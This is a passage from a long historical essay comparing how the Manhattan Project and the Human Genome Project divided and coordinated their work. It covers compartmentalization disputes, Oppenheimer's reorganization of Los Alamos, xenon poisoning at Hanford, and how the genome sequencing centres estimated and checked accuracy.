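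Szilard thought that the largest loss was the methods that remained undiscovered because frustrated scientists had stopped trying, though nobody could measure it. He argued that the project should have given the basic facts to a large group of people, because nobody can tell beforehand who will invent something. He himself did not pursue a cheaper way of making uranium metal until the middle of 1942, because no one had told him that Urey's project already had the starting material. Once he could arrange some tests, they worked almost at once, and another scientist developed the process until it was making two tons of metal a day. Szilard also wrote that one could almost plot morale by counting the lights burning after dinner in Eckhart Hall, the Chicago scientists' building, and that at the time he was writing the lights were out.

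### Who could ask what the bomb was for

Most people on the project could not ask whether the United States should use an atomic bomb, because they did not know they were making one. The scientists at Chicago did know, and on 11 June 1945 seven of them, including Szilard, signed the Franck Report, named after the physicist James Franck. They argued that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited area would lead to an arms race that only international control could stop. Ten days later the report went before the committee advising President Truman on the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the recommendation for a demonstration was rejected.

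In early July Szilard circulated a petition to the president. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, it warned that the United States might bear responsibility for "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Sixty-eight scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August. By then Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was in Europe with Truman, and Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. The Nuclear Museum says that neither Truman nor Stimson ever saw it.

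Groves had personal reasons to dislike anything that came from Szilard. In October 1942 he had drafted a letter to the Attorney General proposing to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war, and only a hasty telegram from Compton stopped him from sending it. On 4 July 1945, as the petition circulated, he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser and once Szilard's employer at Oxford. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* presents this letter as part of a search for ways to act against Szilard. Groves could delay the petition without any rule about compartments, because the only official route to Washington went through him. But the museum also thinks that compartmentalization itself held the petition back, without Groves intending it, because people who did not know what the project was making could hardly sign a petition about it.

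It's hard to say what wider knowledge would have changed. Truman's advisers considered a demonstration and decided against it, and more signatures might not have moved them. Learning the purpose of the work didn't necessarily turn people against the bomb, either. Feynman's technicians were delighted to learn they were helping to fight the war, though someone who heard the same news in the summer of 1945, with Germany defeated, might have felt differently. The rule left the question of using the bomb to a small number of people, most of whom had spent years trying to make it work. Groves could fairly have replied that the decision belonged to an elected government, not to its contractors' employees.

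### Did it cost eighteen months?

Szilard told the Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by at least eighteen months. The Associated Press reported his "best guess" that it could have been ready in about the spring of 1944. These figures don't quite agree, because the first test took place in July 1945, fourteen to sixteen months after the spring of 1944.

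Szilard's reasoning began with the missed idea at Columbia. He told the senators that the Americans should have seen the possibility of a small bomb by the autumn of 1940, and that they would then most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. The British brought it to their attention in the middle of 1941, so the missed idea accounts for about nine months at most. The rest of the delay must have come later, and the 1944 memo includes several examples. Szilard thought that the project took six months longer to realise how pure its plutonium had to be because officials had told him in January 1942 to stop talking to Teller, who lacked clearance. He did not add the delays up in the memo, and he couldn't sensibly have done so, because different groups were working at the same time and a delay in one group held up the bomb by the same amount only if everyone else was waiting for it.

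Some of the delays he described had little to do with compartmentalization. He attributed four lost months to a poor choice of engineering firm and five to the decision to build an experimental reactor in Tennessee rather than near Chicago. He also complained that before December 1941 the government had provided too little money and had frustrated scientists who wanted to involve industry. Even if the Columbia groups had done their calculation in 1940 and had the idea nine months earlier, the project would not necessarily have produced uranium nine months earlier. Someone would still have had to persuade a country not yet at war to build the enormous factories that took most of the project's money and effort.

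Szilard's other judgements in the memo give some reason to doubt him. He gave K-25 no more than a fifty-fifty chance of success, and the plutonium reactors hardly better. Both worked, which doesn't prove his estimates wrong but does suggest that he was inclined to think the worst of the project's managers. He would not have been too surprised if German bombs made with centrifuges had been the first to go into action. He also wrote that no scientist in history had betrayed the trust of the government he worked for in wartime, but Fuchs was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Compartmentalization also limited what its critics could know, and Szilard admitted that the scientists knew too little about the delays to the centrifuge to give an opinion with any assurance.

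Groves answered that compartmentalization had made people concentrate on their own jobs. The senator in charge of the hearing had Szilard's testimony sent to Groves in case he wanted to rebut it. Goldberg's point that the scientists' work was only one of many critical components supports Groves. If construction and industrial production set the pace, better conversation among physicists could have saved only limited time. But the delays at Oak Ridge came partly from scientific problems, and Oppenheimer's suggestion about thermal diffusion helped production.

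No comparison can settle how long an open Manhattan Project would have taken. A few British physicists who could talk freely had the idea sooner, but Britain did not go on to build the factories. Los Alamos was more open than the other sites, but it did a different job, with scientists whom Oppenheimer had picked. An open project might also have leaked more, and a leak to Germany could have done far more harm than a delay of a few months. Groves and Szilard agreed that scraps of information become much more valuable when someone puts them together, but they disagreed about whether the danger of enemies doing so was greater than the benefit of colleagues doing so.

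The surviving record is incomplete about both what the project lost by dividing knowledge and what it protected. We know about the water at Oak Ridge because Segrè insisted on visiting, and about the use for Abelson's columns because his report reached Los Alamos. If a useful connection went unnoticed until the end of the war, nobody had a reason to write it down. Nobody had a reason to record it either when a spy failed to learn a secret because his source didn't know it.

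## The people who saw the whole bomb project and re-divided it

Abelson's columns became useful because Oppenheimer saw what Y-12 could do with slightly enriched uranium and Groves had the authority to order a plant. Very few people could connect distant parts of the bomb project like this, and none of them could see all of it.

### Who could see what

Groves had the widest view. He commanded every site, and according to Thorpe and Shapin's *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (2000), he supervised the technical work at Los Alamos by telephone and teletype from Washington and on frequent visits. He was an engineer who knew little nuclear physics, but he asked useful questions. On 5 October 1942, soon after taking over, he asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate the material needed for one bomb. He expected an answer of about 25 or 50 percent, but they said they thought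 they were right within a factor of ten. In *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Lenfle (2011) quotes Groves comparing himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. The physicists seemed untroubled, but Groves had to decide how large to build the factories. He concluded that nobody could give him a better estimate yet, and he went on building.

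Oppenheimer knew the physics and the laboratory. According to Atomic Archive's *Oppenheimer and Groves*, Bethe remembered that nobody else at Los Alamos came close to him in knowledge. Oppenheimer also heard about the other sites through the laboratory's governing board, which included the people responsible for liaison. But the June 1943 agreement had excluded timetables and production reactors from the exchange of information with Chicago, so he presumably depended on what Groves chose to tell him about those.

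Bethe sat on the same board. Conant followed the project from Washington. An organisation chart from March 1943 shows him above Oppenheimer as the civilian authority, alongside Groves as the military one. Richard Tolman could explain to Groves how a security rule might hamper the physicists, as he had tried to do over the Chicago agreement. Du Pont's engineers knew the plutonium plants in detail. In November 1942 their technical director, Crawford Greenewalt, told a few of the company's chemists that they were going to make a new element by the pound. One of them, Dale Babcock, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)* that he had thought this was heresy.

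There doesn't seem to be a proper count of the people who knew what the project was for. The nearest thing to an estimate is in The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb*. It says that William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter whom the Army allowed to tour the sites, soon knew more than "all but a handful" of the people working there. That is a loose phrase, and it covers only people who understood the project better than a well-briefed journalist. Many more knew that the product was a bomb. Ben Diven, who worked at Los Alamos, guessed in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that "some hundreds" of staff could attend the weekly colloquium, and 68 scientists at Chicago signed Szilard's petition. Los Alamos had just over 2,200 laboratory workers by May 1945, so a few thousand people may have known. That would still be a small share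 of the nearly 130,000 people on the project, and many of the rest found out when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Far fewer understood how the work at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos fitted together, and "a handful" is probably a fair guess.

### The laboratory that changed its bomb

In 1943 Los Alamos planned to use a gun design for both its uranium and plutonium bombs. Most of the effort went into the plutonium gun, because the physicists thought that if it worked, adapting it for uranium would take only minor changes. A small group studied implosion as a backup, and a smaller one worked on the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer did not expect to have during the war.

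The scientists had measured the properties of plutonium on tiny samples from the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, at Berkeley. In April 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor arrived from Oak Ridge, and its atoms split spontaneously five times as often. This spontaneous fission releases neutrons, which would have started the chain reaction too early and made the bomb fizzle. The physicists kept measuring until July and kept getting the same result, which meant the gun design would not work with plutonium.

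They had known that spontaneous fission might cause trouble, but not that the amount of it would depend so much on how the plutonium was made. Nobody could find that out until a reactor had made some, and by then the Army was well into building the huge plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington. The problem exposed a hidden dependency between the factories and the weapon. As Lenfle puts it, the project had a material without a bomb design and a bomb design without a workable material, because the uranium plants were in trouble too.

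Until that summer Los Alamos had four technical divisions: theoretical physics, experimental physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and ordnance and engineering. Oppenheimer kept the theorists and chemists in place and broke up much of the rest. He split experimental physics into R Division, which did research on the gun, and G Division (for "Gadget", the laboratory's word for the bomb), which worked on implosion. He took people from ordnance and elsewhere to form a new Explosives Division, known as X, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky. William Parsons, who had carried the news of Abelson's work to Los Alamos, kept the ordnance division and the uranium gun. The old divisions had mostly grouped people by profession, but several of the new ones grouped them by the weapon they were working on, so people whose problems depended on each other now had the same boss. Oppenheimer also set up several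 committees to coordinate the implosion work.

Lenfle writes that Oppenheimer redeployed the laboratory in two weeks, and Thorpe and Shapin date the new divisions to August 1944. The divisions took much longer to reach full size. By July 1945, X Division had 16 groups and about a fifth of the laboratory's workforce, and X and G Divisions together had almost 35 percent.

Two weeks is very fast for a laboratory of that size, and several things helped. The uranium gun was by then mostly an engineering problem, so physicists could leave it for other work. The small implosion group had been working for over a year and had made some important findings. The staff could also have heard about each other's problems at the colloquium. If Los Alamos had followed the Army's need-to-know rule, every physicist who moved to implosion would have had to learn about it from the beginning.

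Groves could still try to change how the work was organised. He once wanted to put junior Army officers in charge of the enlisted technicians at the explosives sites. Kistiakowsky objected that the officers would know no more than some of the men under them, and that divided authority was bound to damage progress. Groves appears to have given way.

### Why there was a backup

Oppenheimer could turn to implosion because he and Groves had decided at the outset not to rely on one design. Plutonium itself had begun as a backup for uranium. The project's leaders had also avoided relying on one kind of factory. In May 1942 Conant warned Bush that if they dropped some of the methods of separating uranium too soon, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves's rule was to "build both" when one method was good and another promising.

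Researchers call this way of working the parallel approach. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force, began studying it in the 1950s. In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson used the atomic bomb as an example and recommended starting several designs while they were cheap, then dropping the weaker ones as estimates improved. RAND's researchers found that the benefit of each extra attempt fell quickly after three or four.

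Lenfle argues that this literature missed what the bomb project did in 1944. Until the middle of that year its leaders treated the methods as competitors, which led to a crisis. They resolved it by adding thermal diffusion, which they had rejected earlier, running the uranium plants in series, and moving people from the gun to implosion. To combine the methods, someone had to know what each could and could not do, rather than just which was ahead, so running several attempts at once made the integrators' job harder.

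The parallel approach was also expensive, and Lenfle thinks that with more time the leaders would probably have done more basic research first. But the approach suited a project in which nobody knew what the problems would be. In *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (2016), Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil later compared the Manhattan Project with the Navy's Polaris missile programme. They found that Polaris relied on controlling the design process, while the Manhattan Project explored different solutions at the same time.

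### The reactor that shut itself down

Du Pont built three plutonium reactors at Hanford. Each was a large block of graphite with horizontal tubes running through it. The tubes held slugs of uranium, and cooling water flowed around the slugs. The physicist Eugene Wigner and his group at Chicago had designed the reactor with 1,500 tubes. Du Pont built it with 2,004, as the Department of Energy's *B Reactor* page confirms.

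The first of them, B Reactor, began its chain reaction late on 26 September 1944. Rhodes (2006), in *Hanford and History*, follows the next few days largely through Greenewalt's diary. Early on the 27th the operators raised the power to 9 megawatts, less than 4 percent of the 250 it was designed for. The reaction then slowly weakened. They suspected a leak of water, which absorbs neutrons, and shut the reactor down to look for it. At about one the next morning the reactor began to recover by itself. That evening they went back to 9 megawatts, and the same thing happened.

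By now they thought something was poisoning the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Greenewalt plotted the readings and worked out that the poison had a half-life, the time it takes half of it to decay, of 11.7 hours. He couldn't think of a radioactive process that would fit, but by the morning of 29 September John Wheeler, the leading physicist at Hanford, had found one.

Wheeler explained his reasoning in Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*. The reactor recovered when left alone, so the poison must be decaying into something harmless. It had also run well for some hours before it weakened, so the poison probably came from the decay of some other substance rather than directly from fission. Both substances had to last several hours. He looked at the chart of atomic nuclei on the wall and found a pair that fitted, a form of iodine with a half-life of 6.6 hours that decays into xenon-135,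 which has a half-life of about nine hours. Babcock remembered that Wheeler picked three possible pairs and gave each to a team to calculate. Babcock's team had the right pair, but Wheeler finished his own calculation and theirs as well, in 15 minutes by Babcock's estimate. According to Web of Stories' *More detailed account of the Hanford problems*, Fermi, who doubted everything, agreed with the result. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, Norman Hilberry, who helped to run the Chicago laboratory, said he thought Fermi had reached the same answer independently.

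Wheeler had worried about fission products before. According to Babcock, he had calculated that the reactor could tolerate one that absorbed neutrons about three times as strongly as anything then known. Xenon-135 absorbed them about seventy times as strongly (Rhodes says thirty). The physicists had made the measurements behind the design at or near zero power, where too little xenon forms to notice.

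More uranium would produce enough neutrons to make up for those the xenon absorbed. Wheeler calculated that the reactor needed 1.3 percent more reactivity, its capacity to keep the chain reaction going, and the operators began loading the spare tubes. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, recalled that the output steadied at around 1,950 tubes, so 1,500 would have been far too few and 2,004 left little to spare. The operators had already tried adding fuel, which slowed the shutdown, and might have reached 1,950 by trial and error, but Wheeler's diagnosis gave them a reason to carry on. The tubes had to be there already, because nobody could drill new ones through a working reactor and its shield. Rhodes thinks that without the spare tubes, plutonium production would have stalled until Du Pont had designed and built new reactors, and the United States would have had only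 the uranium bomb in time to affect the war.

### Who put in the spare tubes?

The people involved later gave different explanations for the extra 504 tubes. In 1996 Wheeler said that George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, had questioned him about dangerous fission products and then added about 400 of the tubes. Graves thought this account was partly myth. In the Nuclear Museum's *George Graves's Interview*, he said that he and Greenewalt had agreed early on to add a ten percent safety factor to whatever design Chicago sent them, to protect against mishaps in general. Bankoff, who worked on the design, credited Hood Worthington, the head of Du Pont's design effort. He said that a margin of one third was normal in chemical engineering, and the extra tubes did provide almost exactly that.

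Rhodes thinks Greenewalt was worried about corrosion. If the uranium slugs needed a second aluminium can to protect them from the water, the extra metal would absorb neutrons and the reactor would need more fuel. According to Rhodes, Wheeler had assured Greenewalt that there were no unknown poisons. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wheeler's memory, because he could have looked hard for a poison, found nothing nearly strong enough to stop the reactor, and said so.

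The uranium supply also limited the size of the Chicago design. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who worked on the design with Wigner, explained in a reply to Bankoff that uranium was very scarce in the spring of 1942 and that Compton had told them to make do with 200 tons (Weinberg 2004). Much more uranium was available by the time Du Pont joined the project, but the design still had 1,500 tubes. Weinberg had heard that Fermi was the first to suggest a larger reactor and that Graves made the decision.

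Most of these accounts are memories from decades later, but they agree that Du Pont ended up with more capacity than the physicists' calculations required. Probably several people wanted a margin for different reasons. The extra tubes could make up for corrosion, a mistake in the calculations or xenon, so nobody needed to predict which problem would appear. Oppenheimer had to re-divide the work at Los Alamos once the unknown link was discovered, whereas the Hanford engineers had left room for one and could keep the same reactor and teams.

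But leaving room took about 50 tons of uranium beyond Compton's limit, according to Weinberg. Babcock recalled that he and Graves had to take the proposal to the manufacturing director when the shield blocks, which the tubes pass through, were about to leave for Hanford; a few weeks later, it might have been too late.

### Oppenheimer, or the organisation around him?

Many of the physicists at Los Alamos credited Oppenheimer with its success. Fermi said he had known many laboratory directors, but Oppenheimer was unique. Teller, one of the most difficult people Oppenheimer had to manage, called him probably the best laboratory director he had ever seen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will the real Oppenheimer please stand up?*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein wrote in his biography of Oppenheimer that his ability in physics and "astounding charisma" let him do what probably nobody else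 could have done.

Oppenheimer had almost no administrative experience when he was chosen as director, and he had left-wing sympathies. Several of the scientists he was to direct had won Nobel Prizes, which he had not. Shapin called him "a very unlikely choice" in the Harvard Gazette's *Closer look at father of atomic bomb* (2023).

Thorpe and Shapin asked what purpose the physicists' praise of Oppenheimer served at the time. The sociologist Max Weber had used the word "charisma" for a kind of personal authority that he thought modern bureaucracy was replacing, so it is surprising to find it in a huge technical project. But Los Alamos was partly an Army post, partly a university department and partly an engineering works, and people disagreed about who could give orders and who could talk to whom. It also outgrew every plan, including Oppenheimer's first guess that six scientists and a few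 hundred supporting staff might do the job. Early in 1945 the Army officer who ran the post complained that he could not find an organisation chart "which had any meaning". By treating Oppenheimer as an exceptional leader, the scientists could also justify his idea of the laboratory as a place for open discussion among colleagues. Thorpe and Shapin conclude that he and his colleagues created his charisma together. They note that the praise came mostly from physicists, and that he has a smaller role in other people's accounts.

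This better explains why people followed him than how he knew what to do. Bethe's praise was partly for his knowledge, which his colleagues' trust could not give him, although it probably led them to tell him more. *Time*'s *The Bomb & the Man*, about 1945, instead described modern science as an assembly line on which people contributed "without knowing what came off at the end". But someone has to design an assembly line, and the bomb project's leaders had to redesign theirs in the middle of the war.

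Oppenheimer also had advantages that other people had created. *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2003), an essay on his career, argues that he struggled to give a community a compelling aim if it lacked one when he took charge. Los Alamos had one from the start. Lenfle's history suggests that the crisis of 1944 was also easier to solve because a backup existed. An ordinary director might have managed to expand a group that had been working for a year, but even Oppenheimer would have struggled to start one from nothing in July 1944. Nobody can say how Los Alamos would have done under someone else, but engineers and physicists at Hanford also overcame a problem that could have stopped the project, and they did so without Oppenheimer as their director.

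### What the integrators needed

It took both Groves and Oppenheimer to make use of Abelson's columns, because each lacked something the other had. The bomb project had two people who knew very different things rather than the single architect Brooks recommended, and this worked because Groves trusted Oppenheimer enough to act on his advice.

Wheeler had knowledge and access but very little authority. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Wheeler's Interview (1965)*, he described how the theory of fission he and Niels Bohr published in 1939 predicted that plutonium-239 would split, before anyone had made enough to test. Compton then gave him the job of passing Chicago's knowledge on to Du Pont, which had no physicists of its own. Hilberry recalled that Wheeler was the only one of the group willing to move to the company's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware. Szilard had complained that Chicago could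 not teach Du Pont by answering questions from a distance. Wheeler worked in the same offices as the engineers, and he said in the Nuclear Museum's *John Wheeler's Interview (1986)* that Graves's constant questions led him to think of dangers he might otherwise have missed. The Wilmington group also did its own calculations and compared them with Chicago's.

Wheeler could not order extra tubes, though, and even Graves and Greenewalt had to work within Du Pont. The chief engineer had announced that he would accept no more changes from Chicago, but he gave way when one seemed necessary for the plant to work. Oppenheimer had much more freedom inside his own laboratory, where he could break up a division, but he had no such power over Oak Ridge or Hanford. Only Groves could have re-divided the work between sites.

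The integrators also depended on other people to tell them about problems. Haskell Sheinberg, who worked at Los Alamos, remembered that colloquium speakers described their progress and always finished by naming their main problems and asking who could help. Diven said the useful idea often came from someone with no connection to the group.

Du Pont relied partly on people coming forward, but part of Graves's job was to look for things that everyone else had missed. He wondered whether water from the Columbia River would corrode the metal inside the reactor, and a company metallurgist told him that the only way to find out was to build the equipment and run it. Du Pont set up a pilot plant at Hanford with real tubes, real slugs and river water. Graves remembered that the engineers found no corrosion, but that the slugs bounced and chattered as the water flowed past. The engineers added a third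 rib inside the tubes to hold the slugs still.

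## Cutting the human genome into pieces that could be checked

The bomb project needed people like Wheeler and Oppenheimer because its parts kept affecting one another in ways nobody had foreseen. The Human Genome Project had a problem that was much easier to divide. What a laboratory finds in one stretch of DNA doesn't change the order of the bases in another, so laboratories can read different stretches at the same time. But the machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred of the genome's three billion bases at a time, and until someone had sequenced the genome, there was no reference to show where those few hundred bases belonged.

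### Two cuts

The project's scientists cut the genome twice. They first broke human DNA into pieces of about 150,000 bases and put each piece into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Each copied piece is called a clone. To find out which clones were neighbours, the scientists cut them with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. Overlapping clones share some cutting points, so some of their fragments are the same length. A computer used these fragment lengths, called fingerprints, to arrange the clones into a map. According to *Barnacle*, a paper on a program for assembling the genome, people then edited the map by hand.

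For the second cut, scientists broke many copies of one clone into small fragments at random and read a stretch from the end of each. These stretches, called reads, averaged between 460 and 500 usable bases in three of the four main data sets in Ewing and Green (1998), *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities*. In the fourth, which came mostly from machines with longer gels, they averaged about 800. A program then joined reads whose ends matched until it had rebuilt the clone.

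The mapped clones made the puzzle much smaller, though Celera Genomics, a private competitor, tried to do without them. Eightfold coverage of a 150,000-base clone takes 2,400 reads of 500 bases, which make about 2.9 million possible pairs. The whole genome would take 48 million reads, which make more than a thousand trillion pairs. If 20,000 clones covered the genome without overlapping, there would be only about 58 billion pairs, 20,000 times fewer. A good program doesn't compare every pair, so using clones saves less computer time than that, but the program also can't wrongly join two reads that it never compares. This matters because the genome is full of near-copies of the same sequences. A read from a sequence that occurs a thousand times could belong in any of a thousand places, but a single clone may contain only one or two of them.

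### Sharing the work without secrecy

The twenty centres divided the sequencing unevenly. *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence* (Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues, 2004) reports that the Sanger Institute in England and the American Joint Genome Institute, which worked with Stanford, together contributed about 39 percent of the sequence. Seven other centres produced 55 percent, and many smaller groups did the rest. The centres often took whole chromosomes or large parts of them. Genoscope, the French national centre, finished chromosome 14, and Japanese and German groups shared chromosome 21.

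At a meeting in Bermuda in 1997, scientists and funders agreed on rules for how centres could claim regions of the genome on a public index. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* gives the terms. A claim had to cover at least a million bases and lasted no more than a year, and a centre could claim only about three times as much as it had released in the previous year. Mapping a region did not entitle a centre to sequence it until the map was good enough to sequence from. The rules were presumably meant to stop centres from claiming a chromosome and then leaving it unsequenced.

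At an earlier Bermuda meeting, in February 1996, participants had agreed that the centres would put all human sequence in the public domain and release assembled stretches as soon as possible. Some centres would release stretches longer than 1,000 bases automatically every day. The participants wanted to prevent the big centres from gaining a privileged position in exploiting the sequence.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of data to biologists who studied a nematode worm, particularly John Sulston and Robert Waterston. The worm researchers had shared unpublished data to check its quality and coordinate their work. The human project adopted daily release for the same reasons, and also out of fear that gene patents would hold back research. But the principles were partly aspirational. Germany, Japan and France had data-access policies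 that conflicted with them and needed exceptions, and the two main funders, the National Institutes of Health in the United States and the Wellcome Trust in Britain, had to use their influence to get the rule adopted. Some scientists also worried that releasing data early would harm its quality.

Most people at a sequencing centre probably knew as little about the other chromosomes as an operator at Oak Ridge knew about Los Alamos, and their work didn't suffer for it. But unlike the operator, they could find out. This mattered most at the edges of the clones. The 1997 meeting asked centres to state exactly how adjacent clones fitted together, with an overlap of at least 100 bases, preferably in a sequence that occurred nowhere else. If different centres had read the two clones, each could compare its version of the overlap with the other's.

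### How many reads are enough?

Because the fragments come from random places, some parts of a clone get many reads and others none. In 1988 Eric Lander and Michael Waterman worked out how many contigs to expect. Suppose a clone has G bases and a laboratory makes N reads of L bases each. The coverage, c = NL/G, is the average number of reads over each base. A contig ends at a particular read if no other read starts within its length. The chance that any one of the other reads starts there is L/G, so the chance that none does is (1 − L/G)^(N−1), or roughly e^(−c). With N reads, the expected number of contigs is therefore

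contigs ≈ N·e^(−c)

For a clone of 150,000 bases at 4.5-fold coverage, N is 1,350 reads and e^(−c) is about 1 in 90, which gives 15 contigs. At eightfold coverage, N is 2,400 and e^(−c) is about 1 in 3,000, which gives 0.8. A clone can't have fewer than one contig, so at this depth the result is better read as the number of gaps. Adding 78 percent more reads closes 14 of the 15 gaps, and nearly half of all clones would have none left.

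The draft sequence came close to the estimate of 15 contigs per clone at 4.5-fold coverage. According to Kent and Haussler, its 400,000 or so contigs came from about 30,000 clones, an average of about 13 each. The match was partly luck, because the clones were at very different stages. The formula also assumes that a program can recognise any overlap, however short. If the program needs an overlap of 50 bases, the next read has to start within the first 450 bases of the one before, and the estimate rises to about 24 contigs.

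More reads do not close every gap. *Characterization of Contigs*, a table of results from a program that assembled simulated reads, includes human chromosome 21, about 33 million bases of it. The program produced 2,807 contigs at about fivefold coverage and 187 at about tenfold. With reads of 500 bases, the formula would predict about 2,200 and 30. The formula is fairly accurate at low coverage, where most gaps occur by chance, but at high coverage the program produced about six times as many contigs as predicted. Most of the remaining breaks were presumably at repeated sequences, where the program had enough reads but couldn't determine which ones belonged together.

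### Scoring each base

A sequencing machine of the time produced a trace, a row of coloured peaks with one peak for each base. Where the peaks are clear and evenly spaced the base is easy to read, and where they run together it isn't. Phred, the program that Ewing and Green wrote at the University of Washington, reads the trace and gives each base a quality score

Q = −10·log10(P)

where P is the estimated probability that the base is wrong. A base with Q20 has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, Q30 means 1 in 1,000 and Q40 means 1 in 10,000.

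To estimate P, Ewing and Green took reads from 18 pieces of mammal and worm DNA whose sequence other laboratories had already finished. They measured four features of the trace around each base, such as how evenly the peaks were spaced, and counted how often bases with similar features were wrong. From this they made a table of 2,011 lines in which phred looks up every new base, and they tested the table on 58 other pieces. They wanted scores that matched the real error rate and showed where the errors were. If 10,000 bases in a million are wrong, giving every base a 1 in 100 chance of error matches the real rate but doesn't help anyone decide which bases to read again.

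In Ewing and Green's data, between 3.6 and 7.1 percent of the bases in raw reads were wrong, or about 18 to 35 errors in a read of 500 bases. Combining overlapping reads gave much better accuracy. If two reads agree on a base and each has a score of Q20, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, provided their errors are independent. Errors aren't always independent, however. Schmutz and colleagues found that many missing bases came from a chemistry that tended to squeeze runs of G and C together on the trace, and more reads made with the same chemistry would probably have repeated the mistake.

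The 1997 Bermuda meeting set the standard for finished sequence at no more than one error in 10,000 bases, or Q40, for most of the sequence. Over three billion bases, this would allow about 300,000 errors. Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project*, point out that common single-base differences between people occur about once in every 1,000 bases. Sequence with a higher error rate than that would be little help in finding these differences, and the Bermuda standard allowed only a tenth of that rate.

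The meeting also asked centres to check each assembly with at least two restriction enzymes. A program can predict the fragment lengths from the assembled sequence, and the laboratory can cut the clone and measure the actual fragments for comparison. The centre that had sequenced a clone also had to close its gaps, which could be slow. *Assessing the Quality of Finished Genomic Sequence* contrasts the streamlined production of draft sequence with finishing, which took repeated experiments and decisions about what to try next. Finishing the genome took about as much time and money as producing the draft.

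### Checking the centres' work

The centres released their sequence too quickly for journals to review it first, and nobody was likely to sequence the whole genome again to check it, so NHGRI had the centres check each other's work. In the second of these exercises, which covered work finished before September 1997, two other laboratories each examined 37 clones. They reassembled the original data and made new reads where the results disagreed. Judged by the worse of the two reports, 22 of the 36 usable clones met the standard of one error in 10,000, and three had more than one error in 2,000. More than half of the single-base errors seemed to be human editing mistakes, which the checkers could correct without more sequencing.

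The checkers put a clone in the same quality band in 28 of 37 cases, but they often disagreed about its individual errors. The exercises also took much effort from centres already working at full capacity, and Felsenfeld and colleagues suggested leaving the checking to one specialised centre.

NHGRI later asked Schmutz and colleagues at Stanford to do a larger check. They selected clones that seven centres had submitted as finished between February 2001 and mid-2002, and analysed 197 of them, containing 34 million bases. For each clone, they obtained the bacteria carrying it, broke its DNA into new fragments, and sequenced these to three- or fourfold coverage. They combined the new reads with the original ones, finished the sequence again to a very high standard, and compared it with the centre's version. They counted a difference as an error only if the centre's own data supported the correction,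 because the clone might have changed slightly as the bacteria grew.

All seven centres met the standard. Of the 197 clones, 184 had less than one wrong base in 10,000, and 59 had no errors. The researchers found 13 large errors, each affecting at least 50 bases in a row, in 12 of the clones, or one for every 2.6 million bases. Apart from these, the sample had one wrong base in about 54,000. Only one clone failed the standard because of small errors alone.

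Schmutz and colleagues weighted the results by how much of the genome each centre had produced. They estimated nine wrong bases per million and one large error per six million, or about 27,000 wrong bases and 500 large errors in three billion bases. They concluded that the project had beaten its accuracy standard tenfold, if the sample applied to the whole genome. But the sample itself supports only a factor of five. The weighted error rate is probably lower because it includes the Sanger Institute and the Joint Genome Institute with Stanford, which had exchanged 38 clones and checked each other's data by computer, without new sequencing. The computer checks turned up only one wrong base in 651,000, but they can't detect every error. Stanford was also the checkers' own centre. The sample left out clones from early and late in the project, which were more likely to contain errors, and nobody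 checked the 6 percent of the genome that came from smaller groups.

The checks still gave far better evidence about the quality of each piece than the bomb project had for most of its work. Quality differed most between centres, which had different ideas of when a clone was finished. Most of the large errors showed up as possible problems as soon as the checkers reassembled a centre's own data. Schmutz and colleagues blamed lenient rules for joining reads, which they attributed partly to pressure to produce sequence quickly.

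### What a check on one clone could miss

A phred score measures how clearly a machine read a base, but not whether the base is in the right place. Ewing and Green noticed this when their tests showed more errors than expected among bases that had scored 40 or more. Some of these errors came from reads in which two distant pieces of DNA had joined during cloning. The bases were correct, but the sequence jumped from one part of the genome to another.

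An assembly program can make a similar mistake. If two nearly identical sequences lie apart in a clone, the program may skip from the first to the second and leave out everything between them. Several of the large errors in the Stanford sample were deletions of this kind, in repeated sequences where the program had joined reads based on a very small overlap. If the copies lie side by side, the program may pile the reads from both into one, which biologists call a collapsed repeat. Each base in the collapsed copy then has about twice as many reads supporting it, so its score may be higher than it should be. Cutting the clone with enzymes would reveal a large missing piece, but Felsenfeld and colleagues warned that small deletions could be difficult to detect this way. Their exercise found four misassembled clones, with errors of roughly 250 to 1,900 bases.

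Checking single clones also could not reveal errors in the clones themselves. If bacteria had rearranged a piece of human DNA before a centre sequenced it, the centre could sequence the rearranged piece perfectly and still pass. A centre could also sequence a clone correctly but put it in the wrong part of the genome because someone had mislabelled it or because the map was wrong. One of the 37 clones in the 1997 exercise was not the one the centre had originally sequenced. The exercise also did not test for gaps between clones.

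Long duplicated regions, stretches of thousands of bases that are almost identical to stretches elsewhere in the genome, were the hardest to place. People also inherit two slightly different copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent. Two clones that differed at only a few bases might have come from different places in the genome or from the same place on the two parental copies, and reading either clone more accurately would not show which.

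## Putting the genome back together

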